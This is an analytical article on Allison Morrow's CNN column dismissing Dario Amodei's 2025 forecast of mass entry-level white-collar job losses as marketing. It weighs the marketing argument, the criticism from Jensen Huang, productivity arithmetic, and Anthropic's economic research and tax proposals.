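# Allison Morrow on Dario Amodei's "white-collar bloodbath" job-loss warning

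## What did Amodei predict in May 2025, and how did Allison Morrow answer?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an interview published by Axios on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Allison Morrow, a business writer at CNN, replied on 30 May with a column that treated the warning as salesmanship, arguing that an AI company gains when people believe its product is powerful enough to wreck the economy.

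### The warning

On 22 May, before Amodei's warning, Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, at its first conference for developers. The company was by then worth more than $61 billion, according to Goldman and Nolan's *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (2025). In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic called Opus 4 the best coding model in the world and said that a customer, Rakuten, had let it rework a piece of software on its own for seven hours.

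Axios published the interview six days later in *Behind the Curtain*. According to Axios, Amodei gave it "after spending the day onstage touting" what the technology could do. He was probably onstage at the developers' conference, which would mean the interview took place on launch day.

Axios reported Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. Axios paraphrased the figures, and Amodei attached no probability to them. CNN's Clare Duffy pointed out in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment* that 20% would be roughly a fivefold rise in US unemployment. Other reporters soon simplified the time window. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, made it "within five years".

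Amodei also described a future with a cure for cancer, annual growth of 10% and no budget deficit, but with 20% of people out of work. Axios presented this as "one very possible scenario" in Amodei's mind. It differs from his warning about entry-level jobs because it combines his highest unemployment figure with an enormous economic boom. Morrow aimed most of her economic objections at this scenario. "Bloodbath" was Axios's word, used in the headline and the text but in none of the remarks it quoted from Amodei.

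Axios also described how the losses would happen, attributing the account to "Amodei and others". The big AI companies keep improving their language models until the models match or beat people at more and more tasks. The federal government says little because it fears losing ground to China or frightening workers, and most Americans pay little attention. Then, almost overnight, managers realize how much they could save. They stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace their remaining staff with agents, which are AI systems that carry out work on their own. If this is right, hiring would fall before layoffs rose, so job seekers would be hurt first.

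Axios put the turning point six months to several years away. It listed 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 corporate job cuts at Walmart and 500 job cuts at the security company CrowdStrike as early signs. Axios quoted a company statement that mentioned AI only for CrowdStrike.

On the evening of 29 May, Amodei discussed his warning on Anderson Cooper's CNN program. Cooper read out the figures and asked how soon it might happen. In the transcript published by CNN (2025), Amodei neither repeats nor withdraws the numbers. He said the exact impact was "hard to estimate" and talked instead about speed. A couple of years earlier, he said, the models had been about as good as a smart high-school student, but now they matched a smart college student and had reached the level of entry-level office work. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* lists his examples: summarizing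 a document, turning a set of sources into a report, and writing computer code. Amodei said people had adapted to earlier technologies and would adapt to this one, but perhaps not fast enough. He also allowed that things might turn out all right.

Cooper also asked why the head of an AI company would raise the alarm when his competitors sounded much calmer. Amodei answered that the others hadn't said it enough and someone needed to. He defended building the technology despite his worries by arguing that the benefits were massive, that the other American companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped, and that China would win if they all stopped. He advised ordinary citizens to learn to use AI and thought lawmakers should consider taxing companies like his.

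### The column

Morrow's reply was out by the next morning. Anchor Erica Hill named Morrow and quoted the column on air before seven o'clock, according to the transcript of *CNN This Morning* (CNN, 2025).

Morrow begins by arguing that people would take the head of a soda company for a liar or a crank for announcing that soda-making had become so good that it would ruin the global economy, yet they listen when technology executives talk this way. Morrow then restates the warning more loosely than Axios had, as the loss of half of entry-level office jobs "sometime soon", maybe in the next couple of years, and omits the unemployment range of 10% to 20%. The "couple of years" may come from another passage in Axios, where Amodei estimated how quickly companies would shift from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them.

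Morrow objects that Amodei cited no research or evidence for the 50% figure. In her CNN column, she treats the claim as part of the industry's stock story, in which AI "will fix everything, but first it has to ruin everything." She considers the promised world without disease one of the industry's favorite unfalsifiable claims.

Morrow also asks how the economy could grow so strongly when masses of jobless people can't afford to buy anything. "Amodei didn't say," she writes. She asked Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, who could see one way it might happen. AI might raise labor productivity, the value of the goods and services people produce per hour worked, so much that a smaller workforce produced far more. Sojourner estimated that this would require a 30% jump in productivity and called that "a wildly unprecedented vision". When computers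 spread through workplaces in the 1980s and 1990s, he noted, labor productivity grew by just 2% to 3%.

Morrow treats all this as an aside. "The point is, Amodei is a salesman," Morrow writes, and a salesman has an interest in making the product look inevitable and so powerful that it's scary. This is the marketing argument, that an AI company's alarming forecasts advertise the strength of its product. Morrow correctly credits the word "bloodbath" to Axios, then cites the entrepreneur Mark Cuban as evidence that even AI optimists disliked the forecast. Cuban had written on the social network Bluesky that there were once more than two million secretaries, and separate employees to take dictation. He said they were the first white-collar workers to lose their jobs to technology, and he expected new companies with new jobs to raise total employment this time too.

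Morrow found little new in the interview but thought its tone was "calibrated to sound just outrageous enough" to draw attention to Anthropic, days after a major update to Claude. She was also sarcastic about the company's image. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company, and its founders left OpenAI over ideological differences. In her account, Amodei gets to be "one of the good ones" while standing to profit from the technology he says will gut the labor market.

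Morrow turns to what chatbots can do only near the end. She says they summarize documents, write dumb emails and help kids cheat on their homework, but "hit their limits fast": they hallucinate (make things up), get basic facts wrong and can be manipulated. An economic revolution built on these "quasi-reliable text predictors" seemed so far off to Morrow that the warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement). She says the companies should explain how AI could be so destructive and how Anthropic can fix it.

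On the technology forum Slashdot, *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs* introduced the column with a blunter phrase from CNN, "all part of the AI hype machine".

### What Morrow left out

Axios had already printed the accusation of hype, along with Amodei's reply. He said critics respond to such warnings with "You're just hyping it up" and should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" Axios also noted the irony of Amodei praising his technology on stage all day and then predicting what it would do to workers. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction and said workers were already a little better off if the warning reached them.

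Morrow's column includes none of this. In fairness to her, it is a weak defense. "What if they're right?" is a reason to prepare for a bad outcome that may never come, but not a reason to believe in 50% rather than 5%. Still, the column is about this accusation, and its readers would not learn that Amodei had faced it.

Morrow also doesn't mention the Anthropic Economic Index, an ongoing study of what people use Claude for. Axios listed it among Amodei's proposals for preparing the public and reported Anthropic's finding that people at the time used AI mainly for augmentation, where AI helps a worker do a task, rather than automation, where AI does the task instead of the worker. The finding comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, a 2025 paper by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, including Amodei. They matched conversations with Claude to a US Department of Labor database of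 nearly 20,000 work tasks. They counted a conversation as augmentation if, for example, the user was learning something or going back and forth with Claude over a draft, and as automation if the user made a request and took little further part.

The split was 57% augmentation to 43% automation. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in at least three quarters. Duffy reported that Amodei gave CNN a rounder ratio of 60 to 40 and said automation was growing. In the January 2026 edition of the index, augmentation accounted for just over half of conversations on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026).

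The index doesn't support the 50% figure. Handa and colleagues looked at free and individual paid Claude accounts in December 2024 and January 2025. They left out business customers and could not see what people did with Claude's answers, and their data can't be used to estimate job losses. So Morrow's complaint about missing evidence still holds. By leaving out the index, her column even missed an argument in its favor, because Anthropic's own research showed people mostly working alongside Claude while its chief executive was forecasting their replacement. But a column demanding that AI companies show their work should have acknowledged that Anthropic had published some of it.

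The omission of the tax is more damaging, since it bears directly on the words "Amodei didn't say". Amodei had suggested a "token tax" to Axios. Whenever a customer's use of a model earned an AI company money, about 3% of the sum would go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". Tokens are the units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use, as Representative Greg Casar of Texas explains in arguing for a later version of the idea. Despite its name, Amodei's tax would fall on revenue, so no one would need to count tokens. He told Axios that the tax was against his economic interest. He repeated the general idea of taxing AI companies to Cooper, arguing that much of the wealth from AI would otherwise go to them and less to ordinary people.

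Morrow asked who would buy the output of a booming economy if so many people had no wages. Amodei's proposal to tax AI companies and distribute the money to everyone else is at least the beginning of an answer. It is vague, because he did not connect the tax to growth, and "in some way" leaves open who would get how much. Axios suggested that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. That looks doubtful, since raising $1 trillion in a year at 3% would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the entire US economy produced in 2025. Morrow could fairly have called his answer sketchy or too small for the problem, but readers of her column came away thinking that he had offered none.

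Amodei's tax suggestion was also easy to find. Duffy had reported it for CNN on 29 May, and the next morning *CNN This Morning* played the clip of him making it just before Hill read out Morrow's demand that Anthropic show how to fix the problem.

In June 2026, Amodei published an essay proposing "mechanisms such as universal basic income" in case AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He suggested funding them through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*, reported the essay alongside a policy framework in which Anthropic recommended government responses to unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. These proposals come much closer to answering Morrow than anything Amodei said in May 2025.

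Two months later Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill to tax the large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever raised more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care. Amodei had suggested the same 3% rate to Axios. Fortune asked Anthropic whether it supported the proposed AI taxes, but the company did not respond.

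## Was the warning a form of marketing?

Morrow never sets out the marketing argument step by step, but her CNN column contains all the parts of it:

1. Amodei profits if people believe that AI is powerful and that nothing will stop it.
2. The warning encourages people to believe this.
3. He gave it days after Anthropic released a new product.
4. So people should discount the warning.

The conclusion is vague. It could mean that the warning helps Anthropic sell Claude, that Amodei gave it in order to sell Claude, or that AI won't really eliminate the jobs. Any one of these could be true without the others.

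The claim that the warning helps sales is the best supported. Businesses pay for capable tools, so a widely reported forecast of how capable the tools will become is probably good for Anthropic, although it can also alarm voters and lawmakers.

We can infer much less from them about what Amodei intended. He gains if people believe him, but so does a surgeon who recommends an operation. Anyone who sincerely expected AI to displace millions of workers would have to describe it as powerful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay urging governments to act faster, Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. Both an honest warning and an advertisement would include that claim, so we can't tell from it which one we are reading.

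It is reasonable to suspect that Amodei timed his warning to take advantage of the attention reporters pay to a company during a launch. But Morrow also says that little in the interview was new. If Amodei had been giving such warnings before Claude 4 came out, the launch might explain why he repeated them to Axios that week, but not why he gives them.

The premises bear only on how much anyone should learn from hearing Amodei give the warning. They can't show that it is false, because none of them concerns the labor market. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance he is right. If he would have given the same interview whether or not the forecast was true, she should still think 10% afterward. If he was twice as likely to give it if the forecast was true, she should move to about 18%. She should not end up below 10% in either case. Morrow has reasons for doubting the forecast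 itself, such as the missing research and the chatbots' mistakes, but those would apply equally if the forecast came from a professor with nothing to sell.

### Soda and cigarettes

Morrow's comparison with a soda company, which makes the warning sound absurd, overlooks who buys the product. People who buy soda drink it themselves. If making soda ruined the economy, they would suffer along with everyone else and get nothing in return.

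For an employer who buys Claude, by contrast, wages are a cost, so a tool that could do half of the entry-level office work would be valuable for the same reason it frightens the people doing that work. Anthropic has concentrated on business customers, and Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) largely credited the company's soaring revenue to that choice. An AI executive might therefore have a commercial reason to predict ruin that a soda executive would not. The soda comparison fails, but replacing it with a closer one, such as a maker of factory robots who predicts the end of assembly-line work, strengthens Morrow's case.

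Readers argued over a similar comparison in the comments on Slashdot's post about the column. One wrote that cigarette companies had done their best to deny the link with lung cancer, since no company gains by admitting that its product does harm. This reader thought AI executives talk about risks because they believe in them. Another replied that the warning still looked like "backhanded marketing" aimed at shareholders and corporate customers, who would worry about competitors cutting their payrolls first. I think the reply is right, because cigarettes harm the people who buy them, while the employees who lose their jobs to an AI tool are not the ones who buy it.

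Amodei has used the tobacco comparison himself. *AI firms must be clear on risks or repeat tobacco’s mistakes* reports that he urged AI companies to be open about the dangers of their products to avoid repeating the mistakes of tobacco and opioid companies. That is a good argument for candor, but it doesn't show that candor loses Anthropic any business.

But public fear also creates problems for AI companies. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work. It also pointed to local opposition to the data centers that AI companies need to grow. Two months later, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public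 hostility as a key risk in its share prospectus.

Amodei also describes a sales pitch quite unlike the one Morrow suspects. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said business customers can either do the same work with fewer people or do more work with the same number. He said Anthropic pushes them toward doing more whenever it can, though one would expect him to say that on television.

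Nobody seems to have measured whether the warning brought in more business than it drove away. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $61 billion at the time of the Axios interview to $965 billion a year later, but better models and a general rush into AI could by themselves explain that increase.

### Who took up the argument

Doug Belshaw quoted much of the column in his blog post *In this as-yet fictional world, “cancer is cured”*, calling the column "so on-point" and advising readers to "follow the money". He wrote that AI would certainly affect jobs, but certainly not in the way "some rich guy thinks". Amodei's financial interest falls well short of establishing that. Belshaw's second reason is that billionaires' earlier predictions about the metaverse and crewed flights to Mars didn't come true. A poor record is at least evidence about accuracy, but the record he cites isn't Amodei's.

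Romero (2025), in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, also mocks "the people selling the predictions" but makes a somewhat different complaint. Told that AI companies are building something that will take his job, he answers, "Then stop." Romero argues that if Amodei believes his own forecast, he has a duty to prevent the damage or at least compensate for it. This objection is stronger if the warning is sincere. Amodei's usual reply is that other companies, and then China, would carry on without Anthropic.

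By the following spring, critics were making the same argument about the whole industry. In *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of existential risk in 2023, and argued that technology leaders had since switched to warning that AI would kill jobs. In *The billion-dollar justification*, David Stout (2026) argued that the AI giants need people to fear for their jobs. Stout also runs an AI company, so he has his own reasons to want customers to distrust the giants.

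Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have answered Morrow by name. The Slashdot comment about cigarettes is probably the closest thing to a direct rebuttal.

### Keeping workers afraid

In a later column, Morrow raised a different suspicion. Anne Lutz Fernandez, in *AI is Already Disempowering Workers Through Hype*, quotes Morrow's description of a modern form of an old strategy: "Keep workers working by making them afraid of losing their jobs."

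Several chief executives had given her reason to think so. Axios' *Why CEOs are using AI to scare workers* (2025) reported that Andy Jassy of Amazon told employees in June 2025 that AI would probably "reduce our total corporate workforce". It also reported that executives were frightening their staff about AI while urging them to start using it immediately. Futurism compared this to "disciplining labor", meaning the use of threats such as unemployment to hold down wages and discourage unions. Lutz Fernandez cites a MarketWatch survey in which almost two-thirds of respondents said they would take a pay cut to keep their jobs if there were mass layoffs, and 53% would accept extra responsibilities for no extra pay.

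An employer could gain by frightening its own workers, even if it sells no AI. This is a plausible motive for Jassy, or for Jim Farley of Ford, who also predicted that AI would eliminate half of white-collar jobs. It fits Amodei poorly, because hardly any of the people he warned work for him. Other employers could still use his forecast, but that wouldn't show why he gave the warning.

### Jensen Huang's version

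The best-known critic of the warning was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Asked about it in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* that Huang said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it".

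Morrow thought the warning was meant to attract customers, while Huang complained that Amodei wanted to keep out competitors. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI and had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. It also said he stood by his concern about entry-level jobs, but it offered no new evidence.

Amodei was less diplomatic on a podcast that July, calling the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I’ve ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Nvidia then accused him of lobbying, at the expense of open-source AI, for "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect an established company.

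Huang also has products to sell. Nvidia supplies the chips that AI companies run on, so it gains when more companies build AI and loses when governments restrict AI. On the day of his remarks in Paris, Nvidia announced a partnership with the French AI startup Mistral, and Huang said the company had more than 20 "AI factories" in the works across Europe. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reported that Huang had also publicly rebuked Amodei for calling for limits on chip exports to China. Anyone who discounts Amodei's forecast because of his business should also discount Huang's assurance that companies hire more people whenever they become more productive.

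A year later Huang was harsher, calling the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". He said chief executives who made such claims had a "God complex" and were making it harder for the industry to hire.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei answered the charge of hype in 2025 by asking "what if they're right?", which did not address his motive. He addressed it that September, according to Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*, when he said that nobody could be sure, but that job losses were likely enough that Anthropic felt "a need to warn the world".

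His fullest answer came in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, broadcast on 10 June 2026. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "push back hard" against the accusation. He said he discusses remedies such as taxes in every interview, but that social media cuts his remarks to three-second clips that make them look like a stunt. In the longer version Bloomberg released a week later, he says he had always presented the figures as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be", and that he didn't know what would happen.

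Some of this is fair. Amodei proposed a tax to Axios, which Morrow left out, and the next day he told Cooper that the impact was hard to estimate. But Axios published a long article based on its own interview, not a three-second clip, and the article gave the figures without any such caveat.

Amodei's complaint about how people report him has some basis. When Chang asked whether the figure was still 50% or had gone up, Amodei gave no number and said he was "still the same order of concern", but an online summary of the broadcast lists among its key takeaways that he "still expects" AI to eliminate 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs.

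### What Altman and Amodei did next

Amodei's later conduct is better evidence of his motive than a single interview. If the warning was an advertisement, he would likely have repeated it where it would win customers and dropped it once it began to hurt the company. If he meant it, he would likely have kept giving it when it was unwelcome and changed it only when the evidence changed. If Huang was right, Amodei would likely have pushed for rules that would burden his competitors more than Anthropic.

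Altman also predicted job losses, saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong", having expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. By June, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to go public, according to Gizmodo, which attributed the industry's change of tone to AI's unpopularity. Altman's own explanation was that the losses hadn't arrived. He might have said this because he had honestly changed his mind or because he was preparing to sell shares, so the episode doesn't settle much about his motives.

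If frightening people about their jobs had become bad for business by mid-2026, marketing is a less likely motive for executives who kept doing it. This counts slightly against the view that Amodei's warning was marketing. In the same week as Altman's remark, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale.

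Amodei had sounded softer earlier that month. He had repeated the job warning in a January essay, Axios reported. But on 5 May, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services, he sat beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that Amodei might have changed his mind, or might have found optimism more useful while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

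A third possibility is that Amodei did not change his view much. A photo caption in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the Bloomberg interview to 30 April, five days before the event with Dimon. Amodei used the same 90% example with Chang, but called it "the usual hump" and said that automation would eventually get close to 100%. At the event with Dimon, he dwelt on the optimistic half of this argument, though he did warn that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause great disruption. This counts against the marketing argument, because he had a good chance to advertise how far AI could shrink a payroll, with the head of a large bank and reporters present, and he mostly passed it up.

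In June he repeated the full warning to ABC News, this time pairing the job losses with annual growth of 5% to 10%. The timing was open to the same suspicion as in 2025, because Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public that week.

On 12 September he went further and called on AI companies to slow down. Fourteen months earlier he had said it made him angry when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down". He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that the technology's exponential growth was a warning sign. He was concerned about the danger of extremely capable AI, not jobs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that the call came days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

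Asking for a slowdown is a strange way to sell more AI, especially two months before selling shares. The request fits Huang's suspicion better, because Amodei had told Chang that Anthropic was "very far ahead" in model quality, and a company in the lead has less to lose from a pause. But Altman, whose company was behind by that account, also supported a voluntary slowdown.

Some investors didn't think Amodei was helping the company. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026) quotes a fund manager who wished he would "stop scaring everyone" about threats to humanity. Other investors complained that his campaign for regulation was hurting Anthropic. When a director proposed a charm offensive about AI's benefits, Amodei refused. Yet Anthropic then used fear in a television commercial during the World Cup, which opened with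 dark images, including a row of tombstones, and called for "hard questions" about AI. This supports Morrow's remark that being the company that sees the dangers is Anthropic's "whole thing", even if some investors would have preferred a different brand.

The share prospectus, published on 26 October, is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX. But the law requires companies to disclose risks, and those that leave them out are more likely to be sued. It is more telling that Anthropic listed its chief executive's reputation among the risks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company still raised $81.3 billion in November, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the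 offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

The best evidence that Amodei believes the warning comes from inside the company. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati describe a meeting at which Anthropic's economists told him that very fast AI progress could add 4 percentage points to growth and significantly raise unemployment, which he said matched his own thinking. They also report that Anthropic's executives plan to add few people to their staff of just over 3,000, because they don't want to lay people off once Claude can do more of the work. Holding back on hiring also saves money, and executives may not mind reporters hearing about it. Still, executives who saw the forecast only as a sales pitch would have little reason to plan staffing around it.

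## Do the column's economic and technical objections hold?

Amodei could sincerely believe his warning and still be wrong. Morrow gave several reasons to doubt it that don't depend on his motives, and some have held up much better than others.

### The missing source for the 50%

Morrow complained that Amodei cited no research or evidence for his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He still hasn't shown where the figure comes from. In his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defended the forecast in some detail but explained only its timing. He suspected that AI good enough to do most or all jobs might be only a year or two away, and he allowed one to five years for the effect on jobs because many businesses will take years to adopt it.

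That explains Amodei's time frame but not his figure of half. If the technology could do most or all jobs, the share that disappears by 2030 would depend on how quickly employers adopt it, which Amodei doesn't estimate. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that Anthropic's own researchers found people were using AI for only a fraction of the work it could do. "Half" looks like a round number for "a great many", which fits Amodei's later description of his figures as an order of magnitude.

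His wording has also softened. Axios reported that AI could wipe out the jobs. In the essay, Amodei writes that AI could "displace" them, and he later refers to jobs "being disrupted", which may mean that people still do them.

The essay is more useful as an argument that AI will be harder on workers than earlier technologies were. AI is improving unusually fast. Amodei says that in two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. AI also affects an unusually broad range of work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require much the same general abilities, so graduates could switch fields if a machine took over only one, but AI threatens all three at once and would probably be good at any new office jobs too. Amodei also thinks AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so that it will displace people of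 lower intellectual ability, who can't escape by retraining. Finally, AI companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to fix them, which closes the gaps where people used to find work.

The point about breadth matters most for entry-level jobs, because it explains why displaced workers might not be able to move into other kinds of work. The point about ability fits these jobs poorly, since junior analysts lack experience, not intelligence. Amodei himself grants that speed makes the transition more painful but doesn't rule out a recovery. His reasons make large losses more plausible, but they give no basis for choosing 50% over 15%.

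Anthropic has since published a model whose results can be compared with his figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030, without saying how likely each is. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, 90% of it without a worker involved, and creates no new tasks for people. Employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs then falls by 21.5%. Entry-level employment might fall further, but the model doesn't distinguish trainees from senior managers, so it can't show whether it would.

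### What would prove him wrong

Morrow was right to call the promise of a world without disease "unfalsifiable," because the promise, made in the Axios interview, had no date and no way of measuring progress. The jobs forecast, however, can be tested by checking whether unemployment has reached 10% by the end of May 2030.

Amodei only said AI "could" do this and gave no probability, so if the losses haven't happened by 2030, he could call that the lucky outcome. People will also argue about which jobs count as entry-level and white-collar. Unemployment is the clearer test because the government publishes the rate every month.

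Korinek and colleagues tie their scenarios to measures anyone can track, such as the share of firms using AI, the time it saves on each task and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists expect to be able to tell in the next year or two which path the economy is on, although an unrelated shock could make the early signs harder to read. This is some of the work Morrow wanted AI companies to show, and it came more than a year after she asked.

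### A boom with 20% unemployment

Sojourner's figure of 30% is easy to rebuild. Unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei gave the warning, so 95.8% of the labor force had jobs. At 20% unemployment, 80% would. Suppose that the labor force and the hours each person works stay the same, and that output grows by 10%. Output per worker then rises by

1.10 × 0.958 / 0.80 − 1 ≈ 32%.

That is close to Sojourner's number, but it includes only one year of growth. Amodei spoke of 10% growth a year and a period of up to five years. Over five years, that growth would raise output by 61%. With the same rise in unemployment, output per worker would rise by 93%, or about 14% a year.

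Morrow's CNN column, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller*, compares the 30% with productivity growth of 2% to 3% in the early computer age but gives no period for either figure. The 2% to 3% only makes sense as a yearly rate, and even then it is a little high, since official US statistics show labor productivity growing by roughly 1.5% a year in the 1980s and 2% a year in the 1990s. At 2% to 3% a year, a 30% gain would take nine to thirteen years. Sojourner was right to call the vision wildly unprecedented, and several years of 10% growth would be more extreme than the column suggests.

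Economists can nevertheless model an economy that behaves this way. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030 while unemployment reaches 11.9%. The fastest growth of the dot-com boom was 4.7%, in 1999. By the same arithmetic as above, output per worker in this scenario rises by about 13% a year from mid-2026. AI takes over office work and output grows rapidly, but a displaced software engineer can't become an electrician overnight, so unemployment rises too. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought this scenario was really a thought experiment, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers.

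The amount of unemployment depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that office pay adjusts gradually. If it fell at once to whatever level would keep people employed, unemployment would be 3.1%, but office workers would earn 42% less than they would have without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 15.2%. None of these versions reaches Amodei's 20%, but as in the first, AI could do great harm to office workers without raising the unemployment rate.

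### Who would buy the output?

Morrow reasonably asks how the economy could grow when the jobless can't afford anything, and the model provides only a partial answer. Whatever an economy produces is income for somebody, so the money to buy it exists. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, because higher pay for workers such as electricians and builders makes up for what office workers lose. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who end up with 81% more.

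The owners could spend this money on themselves, or companies could invest it in data centers, power plants and machines. Investment also counts as demand, and in this scenario the country has 56% more capital by 2030 than it would have had without AI. The government could also tax some of the gains and redistribute them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep office workers' income where it would have been without AI and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. They also say that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent. In June 2026, Amodei put forward options including basic income, publicly owned investment funds and ways of sharing company equity, but admitted that the right answers were uncertain.

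But people don't always spend the money they have. Wealthy owners tend to save more of an extra dollar than office workers who need it for rent. If investment and government spending didn't make up the difference, sales would fall, employers would lay off more people, and sales would fall again. Korinek and colleagues state that their model can't produce this spiral. They show that the economy would produce enough for everyone, but they assume that the output is bought.

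The boom that Morrow found implausible would make the problem she raises easier to solve, because heavy job losses with weak growth would leave far less money to help people. Korinek and colleagues also modeled a case in which AI is just as likely to replace people on the tasks it takes over, but spreads less widely and saves less, while the supply of capital grows more slowly. In that case, output in 2030 is only 7.2% higher than without AI, workers' total income falls, and compensating office workers would use up 84% of the gains.

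### Secretaries, farmers and the last 10%

Mark Cuban's point about secretaries supports Morrow's argument less than it seems to. Amodei could accept the history, since the loss of a large class of office jobs resembles what he predicts for entry-level work. But Cuban expects new companies to hire people afterward, while Amodei expects unemployment of 10% to 20%.

The answer depends partly on the difference between a job and the tasks that make it up. In Anthropic's example, a nurse draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI might take over the charting and ordering and help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. She would still have a job, probably with some new tasks, such as reviewing care plans that an AI proposes.

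*The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, explains how the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate two effects of technology. Machines displace people from some tasks, while innovation creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but at only about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years. Computers spread through offices mostly in the second, less reassuring period.

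Jobs can also survive because more people buy a service when it gets cheaper. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, total coal consumption went up. Lichtenberg applies this Jevons paradox to lawyers, arguing that if AI makes legal work cheaper, more people will pay for it and the profession could grow.

Amodei's example of AI doing 90% of a job depends on the same effect. A worker who does only the remaining 10% can handle ten times as many cases, so everyone stays employed if customers want ten times as many. If they want only three times as many, the employer needs just 30% of the staff. If AI did 99% of the job, demand would have to grow a hundredfold to keep everyone employed, and if it did 100%, the employer would need no workers at any level of demand.

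Amodei uses farming as an example of how automation progresses. Better plows made farmers more productive, threshing machines took over part of their work, and eventually machines did almost everything. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now the share is in the low single digits. Workers moved to factories and later to offices.

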